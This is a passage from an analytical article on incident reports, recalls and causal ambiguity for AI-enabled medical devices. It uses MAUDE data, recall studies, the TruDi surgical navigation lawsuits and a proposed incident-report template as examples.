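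Selective reporting is a more serious objection. A hospital with a broken scanner has to call the manufacturer for a repair, so the manufacturer learns of the fault even if no patient was harmed. Someone who enters a wrong setting and then corrects it has no such reason to call. If use problems caused harm only 13% of the time, as device problems did, there should have been about 65 harmless ones alongside the ten harmful ones, but MAUDE had reports of eight. So 57 unreported slips, across all 25 devices and almost seven years, could explain the whole difference.

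Whether a problem lies with the device or its use is also open to dispute, and manufacturers, who filed 241 of the 266 reports, have an interest in how it is classified. Five reports concerned a home heart monitor that displayed "normal sinus rhythm" while its user was having a heart attack. The reading may have been correct, since the monitor checks the heart's rhythm and cannot detect a heart attack. One user took it to mean that nothing was wrong and delayed getting help. The manufacturer blamed use error and pointed to the label, but a designer could reasonably blame the screen for giving false reassurance.

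Reuters found a similar ambiguity in at least 16 reports that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic told the FDA that "user confusion" caused some incidents. It told Reuters that the device had missed only one abnormal event and that some incidents involved problems with how data were displayed. If the display confused users, better training would be a poor remedy.

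### One error, from the click to the treatment

Lyell and colleagues describe one radiotherapy error in enough detail to follow it through the workflow:

1. During the Covid-19 pandemic, a member of staff worked on a treatment plan at home, using a laptop with a small screen.
2. The user apparently clicked on the wrong function by accident, which moved the area that the radiation was meant to hit.
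3. The plan went through review and approval without anyone noticing the change.
4. The patient received a first treatment in the wrong place. The report mentioned no adverse consequences.

The setting, the interface and the procedure each contributed. A manufacturer could make the software ask for confirmation before it moves a target and highlight any changes for the reviewer. A hospital could require a larger screen for this work. These measures would not improve the algorithm, but the published account does not indicate that the algorithm made a mistake. The account also does not describe what the reviewer's screen displayed, and a reviewer cannot be expected to catch a change that is hard to see.

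One report like this is enough to justify adding a row to a use-related risk analysis. Boldrick and Fitzgerald note that manufacturers already search MAUDE for possible use errors. For this purpose, manufacturers need to know only that an error can happen, so it matters less that the number of uses is unknown.

### Recalls

A recall is stronger evidence of a fault than an incident report, because the company has decided to act. Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025) explain in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* that the term covers both removals and corrections. A software fix can therefore count as a recall, and the product may stay on the market.

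*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Companies had recalled 43 of them (4.8%). The researchers combined MAUDE reports with manufacturers' safety notices from 18 European countries and recorded which kinds of problem each device had, which could be more than one.

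| Code on at least one report or notice | Devices | Of those, recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Usage problem | 31 | 12 (39%) |
| Software problem | 38 | 11 (29%) |
| Problem with the output | 26 | 10 (38%) |
| Insufficient information | 18 | 9 (50%) |
| No apparent adverse event | 9 | 4 (44%) |

Usage problems were the most common code among the recalled devices. After adjustment for other characteristics, devices with a usage problem had 3.33 times the hazard of recall, which is the rate at which recalls occur over time. Given the data and the model's assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio is between 0.97 and 10.71 (the 95% credible interval). A ratio of 1 would mean no difference, and most of the interval is above that, so some increase is likely, but 12 recalled devices are too few to determine how large it is.

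Ren and colleagues write in their summary that use-related deviations "most often triggered recalls", but their data don't establish this. The 12 are recalled devices for which someone had at some point reported a usage problem. The problem may not have led to the recall, or even come before it. Widely used devices probably attract more reports of every kind, and their faults are more likely to be discovered. This would help explain why even the devices with a report of "no apparent adverse event" had a recall rate of 44%.

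Chen and colleagues instead examined the root causes recorded for 162 recalls of AI devices. Software design was the most common, with 68 recalls. Another 37 were still under investigation, and only two were attributed to use error. This doesn't necessarily contradict Ren and colleagues, because a company that corrects a misleading screen may well record the cause as software design, even if it learned of the fault from users' mistakes. It is also unclear from this category whether the algorithm was at fault. A third study, covered by MedTech Dive, found that diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common reason. This category is similarly ambiguous, because a wrong measurement could come from the algorithm, the sensor or the person who positioned the patient.

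### The TruDi navigation system

TruDi is a system that helps surgeons see where their instruments are during sinus operations. In 2021, Acclarent, then a unit of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to the system. TruDi had been on the market for about three years by then, and the FDA had received eight unconfirmed reports about it, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury. Reuters reported in February 2026 that the FDA had received at least 100 more since the announcement.

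According to the reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. In most of these cases, the system allegedly gave surgeons the wrong position for instruments inside the patient's head. In one, a surgeon reportedly punctured the base of the patient's skull. Two patients reportedly had strokes after damage to a major artery, and each filed a lawsuit in Texas alleging that the AI contributed. In one suit, the plaintiff claims that the product was "arguably safer" before the change.

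Acclarent denies the allegations. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the reports show only that surgeons were using a TruDi system when something went wrong. It said there was "no credible evidence" of a causal connection between the injuries and the system or its AI. Reuters could not verify the lawsuits' claims.

Reports rose from about 2.7 a year (eight in three years) to about 24 a year (100 in a little over four years). If surgeons also used TruDi nine times as often after 2021, the rate per operation stayed the same, but if they used it only three times as often, the rate tripled. The published reports do not show which is closer to the truth. Publicity about the lawsuits may also have prompted more reports, and the FDA sometimes receives several reports about one incident.

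Even a higher rate per operation would not prove that the AI was responsible. According to Acclarent, the machine learning identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points that the surgeon chooses. Most of the alleged errors concerned the position of the instruments, which the system presumably already tracked before AI was added. The fault could therefore lie in the AI, the tracking or the way staff set up the system. The same surgeon performed both operations in the lawsuits, so these cases alone cannot separate the system's effect from the surgeon's.

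Several kinds of data would help to decide the matter:

- the number of operations with each version of the software, and whether the surgeon used the AI features;
- injury rates for the same surgeons and similar patients before and after the update, preferably alongside hospitals that updated later;
- recordings of what the system displayed, with scans or other evidence of where the instrument really was;
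- the result of running the stored data from an operation through the old software.

Rerunning the old software would be particularly useful for investigating an individual case. If it gives the same wrong position, the AI is an unlikely cause. If only the new software gives that position, investigators still need to find out whether the surgeon relied on it or was already in the wrong place.

### What a useful report would record

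Much the same information would make an ordinary incident report more useful. The table gives an invented example in which the hypothetical alert missed a patient's sepsis.

| What to record | Example | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Software version and settings | Version 4.1; notifies the nurse at 30% | Did the problem start with an update? |
| Output shown, and the data behind it | 12% at 2:15 a.m.; last blood count nine hours old | Was the model wrong, and did it have current data? |
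| What the operator did, and why | Nurse noticed a fever at 2:20, saw the low score and decided to wait | Did the score change the decision? |
| What happened to the patient | Doctor diagnosed sepsis at 7:40; patient needed intensive care | How serious was the delay? |
| Exposure | 3,000 patients scored that month, 90 of them with sepsis | How many chances were there for this error? |

Without the nurse's explanation, this event would look like just an algorithm error. The nurse reported noticing the fever but letting the low score override it, which is also automation bias. If the nurse had never opened the chart, the score would not have contributed to the delay.

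The software can automatically save its version, the input data and the output, and attach them when someone files a report, so that a busy nurse doesn't have to type them in. It needs to save them when it produces the output, because an updated model may give the same patient a different score. Someone should also interview the operator soon after the incident, with open questions like those in a usability test, before the operator learns what others think went wrong.

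Exposure, the number of chances for an error to occur, has to come from the hospital's or manufacturer's logs. What to count depends on the error: the number of times someone looked at a score for misread scores, or the number of patients who had sepsis for missed cases. Manufacturers could include these totals in the quarterly updates that Babic and colleagues propose.

Dividing the number of reports by exposure still gives only the rate of reported events. If staff report one missed case in ten, the true rate is ten times the reported rate. A campaign that encourages reporting will also make a safe product look worse. A hospital can estimate the shortfall by reviewing a random sample of patients' records and counting the events that nobody reported.
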